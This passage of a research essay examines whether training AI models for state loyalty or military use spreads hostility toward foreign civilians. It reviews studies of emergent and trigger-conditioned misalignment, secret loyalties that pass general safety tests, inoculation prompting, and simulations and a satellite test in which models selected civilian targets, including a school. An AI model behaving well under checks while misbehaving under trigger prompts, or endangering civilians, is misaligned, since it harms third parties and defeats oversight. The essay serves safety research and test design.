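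The method trains a model on the preferences of one nation's people, but the aim was to reduce political bias, not to make the model loyal. The test questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the improvement is only modest evidence that the new preferences would carry over to unfamiliar subjects. It also doesn't show how the retrained model weighed American lives against foreign ones.

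### Choosing targets in simulated wars

Exchange rates compare nationalities directly but don't involve military decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied decisions about targets in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions of the world, in which models acted as nations over several turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, all without extra military training.

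Drinkall recorded how often the models chose civilian targets and how often they chose dual-use ones, such as a power station that supplies both a town and an army base. He also used a score for the civilian casualties each model would accept, a simulated version of a value that armed forces use in planning.

All three models chose some civilian targets, which violates the principle of distinction, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini, and its average casualty score was 28.4, compared with Gemini's 17.6. Average casualty scores also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stops after one decision could therefore make a model look more careful than it would be in a long conflict.

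Scale AI built Defense Llama from a model in the same family as Llama 3.1, so a developer could start with a model that was already more willing than others to strike civilians and then wrongly blame its own training for the result. Defense Llama might do better or worse than Llama 3.1, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how military versions of these models behave.

Drinkall varied the region partly to look for regional bias, but his main findings compare models. If he divided the simulations evenly, each model had only ten in each region. With so few, a model could strike civilians in three of ten simulations in one region and seven of ten in another, and the difference would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). Comparing the number of strikes or the casualty scores might reveal smaller differences.

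A regional difference might show that a model treats some foreigners worse than others. But the simulation offers few chances to see whether the model would take more care with its own side's civilians, because the civilians at risk in a crisis between states are nearly always foreign to the side choosing the strikes.

### The school in Minab

In November 2026, Vals tested models from eight companies. Vals is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government. One experiment used satellite images of southern Iran, some from as recently as 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The area included a school in Minab where a strike killed over 100 children earlier in 2026, on the day the United States began its main offensive against Iran.

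In a satellite test, Vals asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives in an area that included a school. Under an ordinary request, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in 22 of the 32 trials, more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never selected it. In a separate test using drone images designed to resemble the war in Ukraine, models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and others sometimes identified civilian objects as military targets. The satellite test is easier to interpret because the published account gives its results for ordinary requests separately.

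Opus 5.5 selected the school in 22 of 32 trials, or about 69%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 82% if the trials were independent. The difference from OpenAI's models, which never selected it, is far too large to be chance. But every trial used the same school, so the result doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would select schools in general. Opus 5.5 may have mistaken the school for a barracks, since the two can look similar from above, with long buildings around an open yard. OpenAI's models may have recognized the school, chosen other buildings for some other reason, or declined to pick targets at all.

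Anthropic told Bloomberg that the test assesses Claude's image recognition rather than its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The company called the uses in the report clear violations of its rules and said it was already developing further safeguards. Vals describes the work as a simplified experiment. The experiment left out legal checks, human oversight and the procedures armed forces use to select targets. Vals had no access to the versions of models made for governments, so the results don't directly show how models with national-loyalty training behave.

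The difference between the two companies' models is some evidence against a national explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so a general American disregard for Iranians would not explain why one company's model selected the school so often and the other's never did. Differences in recognition or willingness to help are more likely explanations, although the models could also differ in how they treat Iranians.

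Vals found that Anthropic's models became more prone to military targeting over time, following a January 2026 revision of the company's constitution that increased its support for national security uses. The timing doesn't show that the revision was the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Even if it was, a model more willing to help with military requests would not necessarily care less about foreigners.

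### Error, compliance and disregard

A model can endanger foreign civilians because it fails to recognize them, because it complies too readily, or because it gives their lives less weight. Some simple arithmetic shows why these are easy to confuse. Suppose Norland's army asks a model to pick military targets from images that include schools:

chance of marking a school = chance of complying × chance of picking the school if it complies

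The original model complies with 30% of these requests and picks the school in 30% of those, so it picks the school in 9% of all cases. A developer then removes most of its refusals, and compliance rises to 90%. The model still picks the school 30% of the time when it complies, so the overall rate triples to 27%, even though its regard for Norlanders and Sudrians hasn't changed.

A different developer gives the original model hostile loyalty training. The resulting model is as careful as before with Norland schools but marks Sudrian schools much more often.

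| Invented model | Norland schools marked | Sudrian schools marked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 9% |
| After removing refusals | 27% | 27% |
| After hostile loyalty training | 9% | 27% |

Both retrained models are equally dangerous to a Sudrian school, but only the one with hostile training treats Sudrians worse than Norlanders. A test that used only Sudrian schools would give the same result for both. Vals's satellite test has this limitation because it measured how often models selected an Iranian school but had no matching test with American schools. Military developers often want fewer refusals, so we should expect a higher rate of harmful targeting after military training even if the model's attitude to foreigners stays the same.

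Even a gap between home and foreign schools could come from poor recognition rather than disregard for Sudrians, if the model learned from many more images of Norland schools. Sudrians would still face a greater risk, and the developer would still need to fix it. But poor recognition could not explain the gap if the model marked more Sudrian schools even when the prompt stated which buildings were schools.

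Even if the error rates were equal, most of the errors would affect Sudrians, because Norland's army would use the model mostly on images of Sudria. If the army checked 1,000 schools in Sudria and 10 in Norland, a model that wrongly marked 27% of each group would mark about 270 in Sudria and 3 in Norland.

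## What makes the effect spread or stay contained?

The model that marked more Sudrian schools after hostile loyalty training was hypothetical, and a real model might not behave that way. A supplier training a model for a state makes many choices, such as the tone of the answers and which layers to change. Experiments on other kinds of training suggest that these choices affect how far the trained behavior spreads, although some mainly make the spread harder to detect.

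### How harmful the training answers are

A small 2026 experiment, reported on an online forum, tested whether training a model for surveillance and autonomous weapons work could cause emergent misalignment. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such work prompted the experiment.

They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model separately on three datasets, each with 3,000 user questions with bad answers. Two datasets encouraged people to give up privacy, one mildly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash action when the risks were unclear. They then asked each of the three resulting models open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as emergently misaligned if it was coherent, scored low for alignment and had little to do with the subject of the training data.

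After training on the strong privacy data, 11.25% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 0.25% after the mild privacy data, the same as before training, and zero after the rash-action data. The average alignment score fell from 74 to 55 out of 100 with the strong data but rose to 79 with the mild data.

This looks like a threshold, which the persona account could explain. Careless people often give mildly bad advice about passwords, so it is weak evidence of malice, but only a few kinds of people would urge users to give up their privacy altogether. The experiment is too small to establish a threshold, though. It used one model, and the strong and mild datasets may have differed in more than strength. The paper also suggests that more training data might have changed the two null results.

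The result is even weaker evidence about government work. The model learned to give users bad advice, which is quite different from helping an analyst trace a suspect's phone, and the rash-action data wasn't about weapons. The authors conclude that training for mass surveillance could cause emergent misalignment. Their result is compatible with this, but they didn't train a model to carry out surveillance.

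Harmful answers can look harmless, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Training on mild answers may also generalize in other ways, as it did when the dry economics data shifted GPT-4.1's politics. The privacy result suggests only that training a model to mildly favour Norland is less likely to make it malicious in general than training it to show open contempt for Sudrians.

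### Documents and assistant answers

Governments hold a lot of text that was written for people to read, not as chatbot answers, such as doctrine manuals and intelligence reports. Vetter and colleagues tested whether text written for people can cause emergent misalignment. They had found internal features that made models misaligned, and they searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most strongly. Many of the pages they found were about villains, manipulation or domination, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces.

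They turned the pages into training data in two ways. In one, a language model wrote a question to go with each page, and a second model tidied the page while keeping its content and tone. In the other, a model used the page only as a starting point to write a new question and answer.

The tidied human text never caused clear misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. The same model trained on the machine-written pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent answers 9.6% of the time. Machine-written pairs based on random web pages produced a misalignment rate of only 4.0%, so content mattered too.

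The question-and-answer format alone wasn't enough to make the effect spread, since the tidied pages also came with questions. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the important difference was the machine's phrasing or how well the text worked as a reply. A page about a villain is usually written by a fan of the story, so perhaps it mostly teaches a model about villains. A machine-written answer may instead present the villain's attitude as the assistant's own.

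Training on human writing can cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. One dataset used the answer with the most votes for each question, and the other used the answer with the fewest. Both caused broad misalignment, and the answers with the fewest votes caused more.

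The result for the popular answers is surprising, since they were presumably mostly correct and helpful. One explanation is that further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains. If so, a model could become somewhat misaligned after training on harmless material, such as text about pontoon bridges, and its developer might wrongly blame the loyalty examples in the same dataset.

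Training on doctrine manuals as plain text seems less likely to change the assistant's character than first turning them into questions and answers, as EdgeRunner AI did with its military documents. The question-and-answer format is closer to the form that caused misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiment. The conversion shouldn't matter much for a neutral page about bridge loads, but converting an intelligence report that describes Sudrians with contempt could teach the assistant to state an officer's opinion as its own.

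A supplier could also use the conversion to remove the contempt, by telling the rewriting model to keep the facts and use neutral language. A friendlier tone reduced the spread of right-leaning economics in GPT-4.1. The supplier would still need to check the output, because an officer's choice of facts can be one-sided even when the wording is polite.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

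A model can behave well on ordinary questions and badly when something in the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call this "conditional misalignment" in their paper of that title.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard open questions, no more than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then repeated the questions with a system prompt instructing the models to format their answers as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, they were 25.0% and 43.3%.

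The good data had mostly hidden the problem. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with correct code, they did see misalignment on ordinary questions once 75% of the code was insecure. The good data in the newer experiment was conversation, which looks nothing like code. This difference may have made it easy for the models to learn one way of behaving around code and another for everything else.

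Another of their datasets is a better parallel to national loyalty. It consisted of recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original on a test of common misconceptions, so a routine check of its truthfulness would have found nothing wrong.

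Data that is normal on most subjects and hostile about one country has the same structure, with Sudria in place of fish. By analogy, a model trained on it could pass every general safety test and still give harmful advice to a student who mentions that she grew up in Sudria. The hostility would have spread to an unrelated task, but only for Sudrians. CrowdStrike suspected something similar in DeepSeek-R1, although the evidence is disputed.

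Training on good data afterwards reduced misalignment more than mixing it in with the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, which was very low but still about ten times the rate without that prompt. The remaining misaligned answers all came from two of the eight questions.

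Training a model on good conversations may repair its behaviour less well in other settings than in chat. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. A military planning tool is more like an agent than a chatbot, so a supplier that retrained and tested its model only in conversation could miss the behaviour that matters most.

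A line in the training data can become a trigger even if the developer never thought about it. In another forum report, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 10,000 helpful conversations to make a well-behaved control model. Qwen's software automatically added a line to every example telling the model that it was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Over three training runs, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with the line and between 1% and 2% of the time without it. The original model gave none with or without the line.

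The line also made the trained model less coherent, and the report's main figures exclude incoherent answers. With every answer in the first run included, the rates were 3.5% with the line and 1.9% without it. The effect came almost entirely from requests for practical advice, for example about debt or faulty brakes, rather than from abstract questions about values. Some of the supposedly helpful conversations may have contained mildly harmful replies, which could explain why the model became misaligned at all.

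A model built for Norland would probably have its own identity line, naming the ministry it serves. If that line appears in every training example, the loyalty and any hostility that comes with it may be strongest when the line is present. Zhao and colleagues' results with system prompts also suggest this. A developer could also deliberately set such a condition, since research on secret loyalties has found that a trained loyalty can stay confined to chosen conditions.

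This kind of containment protects only some people. If hostility appears only under the ministry's prompt, a Norland schoolchild who uses the same model without that prompt is safe from it. But the army will use that prompt when it plans a strike, so Sudrian civilians are still in danger.

### Loyalty as a duty within a role

A developer might avoid some of these problems by training loyalty as a professional duty rather than as a feeling about a country. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for models that act on a person's behalf, such as in a rent negotiation. They define a loyal agent as one that doesn't reveal information the other side could exploit, and doesn't let the other side's manipulation change its decisions.

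For the first of these duties, they used reinforcement learning with a second language model as the opponent. The agent writes a reply, the opponent tries to work out the client's secrets from it, and a judge scores the result:

reward = U − 0.5 × L

U is progress on the client's task, from 0 to 1. L is leakage, the share of the secret information the opponent could recover, with more weight on the more damaging secrets.

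Suppose an agent buying grain for Norland has three secrets: the highest price Norland will pay (weight 3), the date Norland's stocks run out (weight 2) and the name of a rival seller (weight 1). The agent's reply reveals the date completely (1), gives a partial clue to the price (0.33) and reveals nothing about the rival (0). Leakage is then (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or about 0.50. If the reply makes good progress (0.67), the reward is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. An agent that says nothing useful leaks nothing but also makes no progress, so its reward is 0.

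The training worked well on the researchers' own test:

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task progress before | Task progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

An agent might protect secrets by lying about them. Huang and colleagues checked for this in 500 replies from each model before and after training. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, and the rates before and after were similar. The models became better at taking a client's side without becoming noticeably less truthful, which is an encouraging sign about factual slant.

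Huang and colleagues' work gives much less evidence about concern for outsiders. They write that safety, the law and the welfare of third parties take precedence over loyalty, but the reward covers only the client's progress and protecting the client's secrets. They left out cases in which the law requires disclosure, and their main tests don't measure whether the trained models care less about what happens to the other side. How a model treats a landlord who could lose some rent is also weak evidence of how it would treat a civilian near a military target.

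This kind of loyalty also goes to whoever the client is, so the same model should bargain equally hard for Sudria if Sudria hires it. Sudrians would be clients in some training examples and opponents in others, so the model is less likely to learn contempt for any one nation. This would probably not satisfy a government that wants a model to stay loyal even after someone steals it. But if the government only needs a good negotiator, it can get one without training the model to prefer Norland in general.

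### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting is a way to limit what the model learns from it. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then omits that instruction when people use the model. As in the security-course control, the request gives the assistant an innocent reason for its answer.

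Inoculation prompting can work well on ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. But they also found that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model later gave misaligned answers not only with that prompt but also with harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A prompt that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect produced especially high rates of misaligned answers.

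The security-course data has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question looked like a teacher's request, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models. So having Norland officials openly ask for one-sided answers in the training data may help contain the effect, but the model could still behave badly whenever a request looks official.

Two changes to the training reduced the problem. The researchers tested them with trivia questions that had confidently wrong answers and an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia. They then asked the trained models the standard open questions under the same prompt.

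| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, no reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, reasoning included | 3.1% |

The two models had different inoculation prompts, so only comparisons within each model are fair. Training a model on its own answers helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek but not a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Including the reasoning may help because it states the innocent explanation, that the user asked for a wrong answer. Oddly, DeepSeek kept most of its improvement when the reasoning was removed and only the empty markers around it remained.

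Inoculation can also suppress behaviour the developer wants the model to learn. In one of several small-model experiments that other researchers published on a forum, the goal was to teach a model to answer in French but not playfully. A fixed inoculation prompt against playful answers also stopped the model from learning to answer in French. Using thousands of different wordings of the prompt brought back most of the French, but in most of their other experiments, varying the wording also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

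The researchers also found that prompts unrelated to the bad behaviour, such as one about a chess player, sometimes reduced emergent misalignment too. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model under a different prompt from the one used in training. They couldn't tell how much of the effect this change of prompt explains, and most of the results rest on a single training run per condition.

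A supplier to Norland could inoculate the model by telling it, in every one-sided training example, that it is writing for the information ministry. This might protect people who use the model for other things. But the ministry would presumably give the model a very similar instruction, which would bring back whatever the training had taught, including any contempt for Sudrians.

### Other defences during training

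Inoculation changes the prompts, but a developer can also change the training process. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They wanted a defence that prevents broad misalignment but still lets the model learn its narrow task, learn harmless tasks well and stay coherent.

Two of the methods penalize the model for moving too far from a safe version of itself. One compares the probabilities that the two versions give to possible outputs, and the other compares their internal activations. These penalties discourage good changes as well as bad ones, so a developer who wants to change the model a great deal, such as by giving it a new loyalty, might have to either weaken the penalty or accept that the model will learn the loyalty less well.

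A third method adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The idea resembles inoculation. If the added direction already makes the harmful answers likely, training should build less of the same tendency into the weights. For national loyalty, a developer might instead need a direction for contempt towards foreigners, and would have to find one that doesn't also contain ordinary loyalty.

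The fourth method mixes general training examples into the narrow data. Kaczér and colleagues got the best results overall with a version that used examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than a misaligned model did. These examples presumably best distinguish good behaviour from bad, so each one does more to keep the model aligned than a random example would.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still a form of data mixing, which in their experiments could hide misalignment instead of removing it. They didn't test this more careful selection, so it might work better. A supplier could also choose examples closer to the risk, such as ordinary, helpful answers to Sudrians. If the good examples cover the same people and subjects as the one-sided ones, the model can't as easily learn to behave well except when Sudria comes up.

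### Predicting the spread

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a straight line to the transformed rates for two subjects, which could help developers predict, before releasing a model, how far a behaviour will spread. For medical and home-repair advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation across five models and many training settings.

Predicting the behaviour of a new model is harder. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Some models also departed from the pattern. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, an OLMo model had a slope of 0.16 for medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. A supplier that relied on the usual slope would have considerably overestimated how much the training changed the OLMo model's medical advice, and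 could underestimate the change in another model.

Common ways of restraining training made little difference to the slope. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, limiting the complexity of the weight changes or penalizing large weights changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model. For medical and home-repair advice, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 across all five models, while training the last three gave 0.37.

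An invented example shows what this could mean for Norland. Suppose that a model's answers slant towards Norland on fishing rights, the training subject, and the developer wants to know how often they will slant on border disputes. Both lines have an intercept of −0.5, and the slopes are the two that Mukherjee and colleagues measured:

| Slanted answers on fishing rights | On border disputes, first layers trained | On border disputes, last layers trained |
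|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 20% | 15% | 21% |

Training the last layers reduces the spread when the model has learned the slant thoroughly, but in this example it slightly increases the spread when the model has barely learned it. This happens because the transformation turns a rate below 50% into a negative number, and a smaller slope brings that number closer to zero, which means more spread. Lines fitted to real data may also have different intercepts, so the size of the benefit would have to be measured. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that training the last layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice once the model had learned the behaviour well.

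The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy. Favouring a user's country could be closer to sycophancy than to dangerous advice, in which case the method might not contain it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only these two traits, in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and don't know why the choice of layers matters much less for sycophancy than for dangerous advice.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the more closely a model fitted its harmful training data, the more misaligned it usually became elsewhere. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, looking for one that would fit the data with less misalignment. When they tested on more than 200 questions, no run that fitted the data better scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run that fitted it worse. If partisanship spreads in a similar way, adjusting the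 learning rate schedule is unlikely to give Norland a thoroughly partisan model with no side effects.

A simple statistical model partly predicted which questions would go wrong, using only the activations that each question produced before the harmful training. It explained 20 to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the later answers were. This could help a supplier decide which questions about Sudria to test first, although at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

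Any such prediction also depends on the prompt used to collect the data. Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data models gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, so a line fitted to those answers would predict almost none in other subjects. Under the coding prompt, more than a fifth of the same models' answers were misaligned. A supplier would therefore have to measure the spread under the ministry's own system prompt, and again whenever the ministry rewrote it.

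## How could the question be tested directly?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model to serve a state, real or invented, and then measures how it treats foreigners. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to be pro-America, but their main results compare companies rather than people. Two other experiments come close.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 additional pre-training on government-scripted Chinese news articles. They trained other copies on unscripted state news about the same topics and dates, and on random Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, though less so, and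 without these comparisons the researchers would have overestimated the effect of the scripts. The answers show the model's attitude to a government, which is different from how it treats foreigners.

*Helping Friends, Harming Foes* describes an experiment on how a model treats outsiders, defined by personal preferences rather than nationality. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 4,000 examples in which it had a favourite fruit. On questions unrelated to fruit, it agreed with users who liked the same fruit and contradicted users who disliked it. They then tested the trained model with film preferences and philosophy questions, and found no significant difference from the original model.

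In a second version, the model learned to help users who shared its taste and to hedge or refuse with others. This did seem to carry over to politics. When told in the prompt that it supported the Democrats and that the user was a Republican, the model wouldn't give a definite answer to an easy question about prime numbers. But the researchers judged this by reading examples, and the effect disappeared when the prompt contained only hints of the user's party.

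These results suggest that a rule about helping one's own side doesn't spread easily, at least when the sides are arbitrary. When 75% of the training examples showed disagreement, the model's agreement fell with everyone, from 83.5% to 69% with users who shared its taste and from 72% to 67% with the others. A tester who trained a model mostly on unhelpful answers to Sudrians and then tested it only on Sudrians could therefore mistake general unhelpfulness for hostility toward them.

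### Five training sets

Researchers could test the question directly by fine-tuning copies of the same model on five datasets that differ in one respect at a time. Suppose a user asks about a new Sudrian railway that runs to the Norland border.

| Training set | What the training answer contains |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The line's gauge and daily capacity |
| Loyalty | The same facts, and what Norland should ask for in trade talks |
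| Adversary | The loyalty answer, and a warning that Norland's opponent could move troops on the line |
| Contempt | The adversary answer, and a remark that Sudrians are too servile to object to the cost |
| Duties | The adversary answer, and a reminder that passengers and rail staff are civilians whom Norland must spare |

Comparing the knowledge model with the original shows the effect of military text and fine-tuning alone, which matters because further training can undo some of a model's earlier safety training, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Comparing the loyalty model with the knowledge model isolates the effect of having a state as principal, and comparing the adversary model with the loyalty model isolates the effect of naming an opponent. The contempt and duties models should each be compared with the adversary model, since they add different attitudes to the same loyalty and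 rivalry.

The answers in each dataset also have to be about the same length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) recommends this control, and reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. The knowledge answers would therefore need extra engineering detail to match the others. All the factual claims should be true, because *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can itself cause misalignment. The developer should also remove refusals from all the models or from none, since FitzGerald and colleagues treat removing refusals separately from teaching military knowledge.

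Each dataset also needs a mirrored version in which Sudria is the principal and Norland the rival. If loyalty causes a gap between Norlanders and Sudrians, the gap should reverse in the mirrored model, and if it stays the same, something else must have caused it. Terry, for example, could see that his two sports models had changed politically in much the same way only because he had trained both.

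The datasets might not have to be large, since Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with 200 answers. But some models hardly change at all. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

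A rise in bad answers from 5% to 10% is a shift of about 0.05. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. A national-loyalty test should therefore use several models and confirm that each one learned the loyalty.

That check could be a negotiation in which the model has to protect Norland's interests. The scoring should count refusals as well as leaked secrets, because *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) found that training mostly replaced leaks with refusals. It tested thirteen models on loyalty to one party, and some of them refused too much.

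### Real and invented countries

An invented country doesn't appear in a model's earlier training data, so it's easier to attribute a new gap in how the model treats Norlanders and Sudrians to the training being tested. The names can still affect the results. Bladon and Bent found that models preferred some made-up countries because of how their names sounded, so the tester should swap the names between training runs. The tester should also run the tests on the original model with a prompt saying that it works for Norland, because Chen found that a group label alone can produce some favouritism.

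However, a model might act differently in an invented war than in a real one, because it could treat the exercise as fiction in which nobody dies. Tests with real countries avoid this problem, but the models already treat those countries differently from one another. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Khorramrouz and Levy found that three American models refused harmful requests aimed at Americans less often than requests aimed at any of twenty other nationalities. Comparing the trained model with the original therefore matters most when the test uses real countries.

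Training text for real countries is easy to find. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles. These would need rewriting to fit the five datasets, because state media mixes facts, loyalty and attacks on rivals.

If the harm appeared only with real countries, the training probably brought out associations the model already had. If it also appeared with invented countries, loyalty training could create hostility towards people the model had never read about.

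### A measure for each outcome

To measure concern for civilians, the tester could write each case in four versions that differ only in whether the people at risk are Norlanders, Sudrians, people of unstated nationality, or citizens of Vesmark, an invented country with no part in the dispute. For example, a planner asks how much warning to give villagers before demolishing a bridge they use. If the model recommends 48 hours for everyone except Sudrians, who get 12, it is treating Sudrians worse. If Vesmarkers also get 12, the problem is disregard for foreigners rather than hostility to an enemy.

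The version without a nationality is the baseline. Training could change favouritism more than hostility, or the reverse, since *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced positive language about "us" and negative language about "them" to partly distinct pathways in four older models.

A planner may not ask about the villagers at all, so it also matters whether the model mentions them unprompted. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a prompt with no moral vocabulary and searched models' reasoning for words such as "civilians" and "disproportionate". In one scenario, 37% of Claude Opus's Japanese answers used a term for moral duty, while 3% of its English answers used "moral". This is another reason to keep a test in one language. The researchers chose their keywords after reading the answers, but a new test should set them beforehand.

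*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) describes a subtler measure. The researchers assigned nationalities to a model and to the person in a short story, then had the model predict how strongly that person felt an emotion. The models predicted stronger feelings when the nationalities matched. A loyalty-trained model could take the same test without an assigned nationality, which would show whether it rates Sudrian grief as milder than it did before the training. But underestimating someone's grief doesn't imply a willingness to harm them, so this test can only supplement the other measures.

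Testing for factual slant requires questions with settled answers, where some possible errors flatter Norland and others damage Sudria. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) tested agreement with both kinds of falsehood about world leaders, and found that agreement was less sensitive to the damaging ones. A test that used only damaging falsehoods about Sudria could miss a model that had begun to exaggerate Norland's virtues.

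Invented countries have no settled facts, but the prompt can supply them. It could include a short report by neutral investigators who found that a Norland patrol fired first, followed by the question of who fired first. A harder version could add conflicting accounts from a Norland ministry and a Sudrian newspaper, and vary which is right. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) uses a similar setup with members of a model's own group and outsiders.

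To test for hostility in unrelated tasks, the tester should give the model ordinary work, such as writing appointment software for a clinic, again in the four versions. The tester should then try working attacks on the finished software, as Hirundo did, and report refusals separately. General ability should also be tested, because a model that writes worse software for everyone may just be less capable. Domingues and colleagues found that Ministral, the model with the largest shift, had also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests.

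A standard misalignment test is not enough. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but an average shift of 0.18 on discrimination. A supplier that used only those questions could miss the kind of harm that matters here.

The tests should also leave out questions too close to the training data. A contemptuous answer about another Sudrian railway would show only that the model had learned what it was trained on. The remaining questions could move gradually further from the training data, from Sudrian trade to Sudrian clinics to spreadsheets that mention no country. If hostility declined steadily along this range, that would support the similarity explanation that Li and colleagues favour.

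A tester could also examine the model's activations. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) found a hostility direction by comparing a model's activations during hostile and non-hostile responses to outsiders. Adding this direction to the activations made the model's responses more hostile. The tester could measure whether loyalty training shifts a model's activations in this direction when an ordinary request mentions a Sudrian.

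### Military wording

Every test should run both with and without military wording, because misalignment can be conditional, appearing only when the prompt resembles the training data. The clinic could be ordinary or belong to an army's medical corps, and the system prompt could be generic or the ministry's own.

Harm could also spread in the other direction, from military training into civilian use. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training answer was appropriate in its setting, but the trained models behaved the same way in settings where it was inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Similarly, a model trained to give staff officers blunt estimates of enemy losses, which may be what they need, could wrongly use the same tone when a teacher asks about Sudrian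 refugees.

### How many answers

Suppose that the knowledge model writes seriously flawed software for Sudrian clinics 5% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 10% in the loyalty model. By convention, the test should have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one, and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real one. The usual approximation for the number of answers from each model is:

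n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

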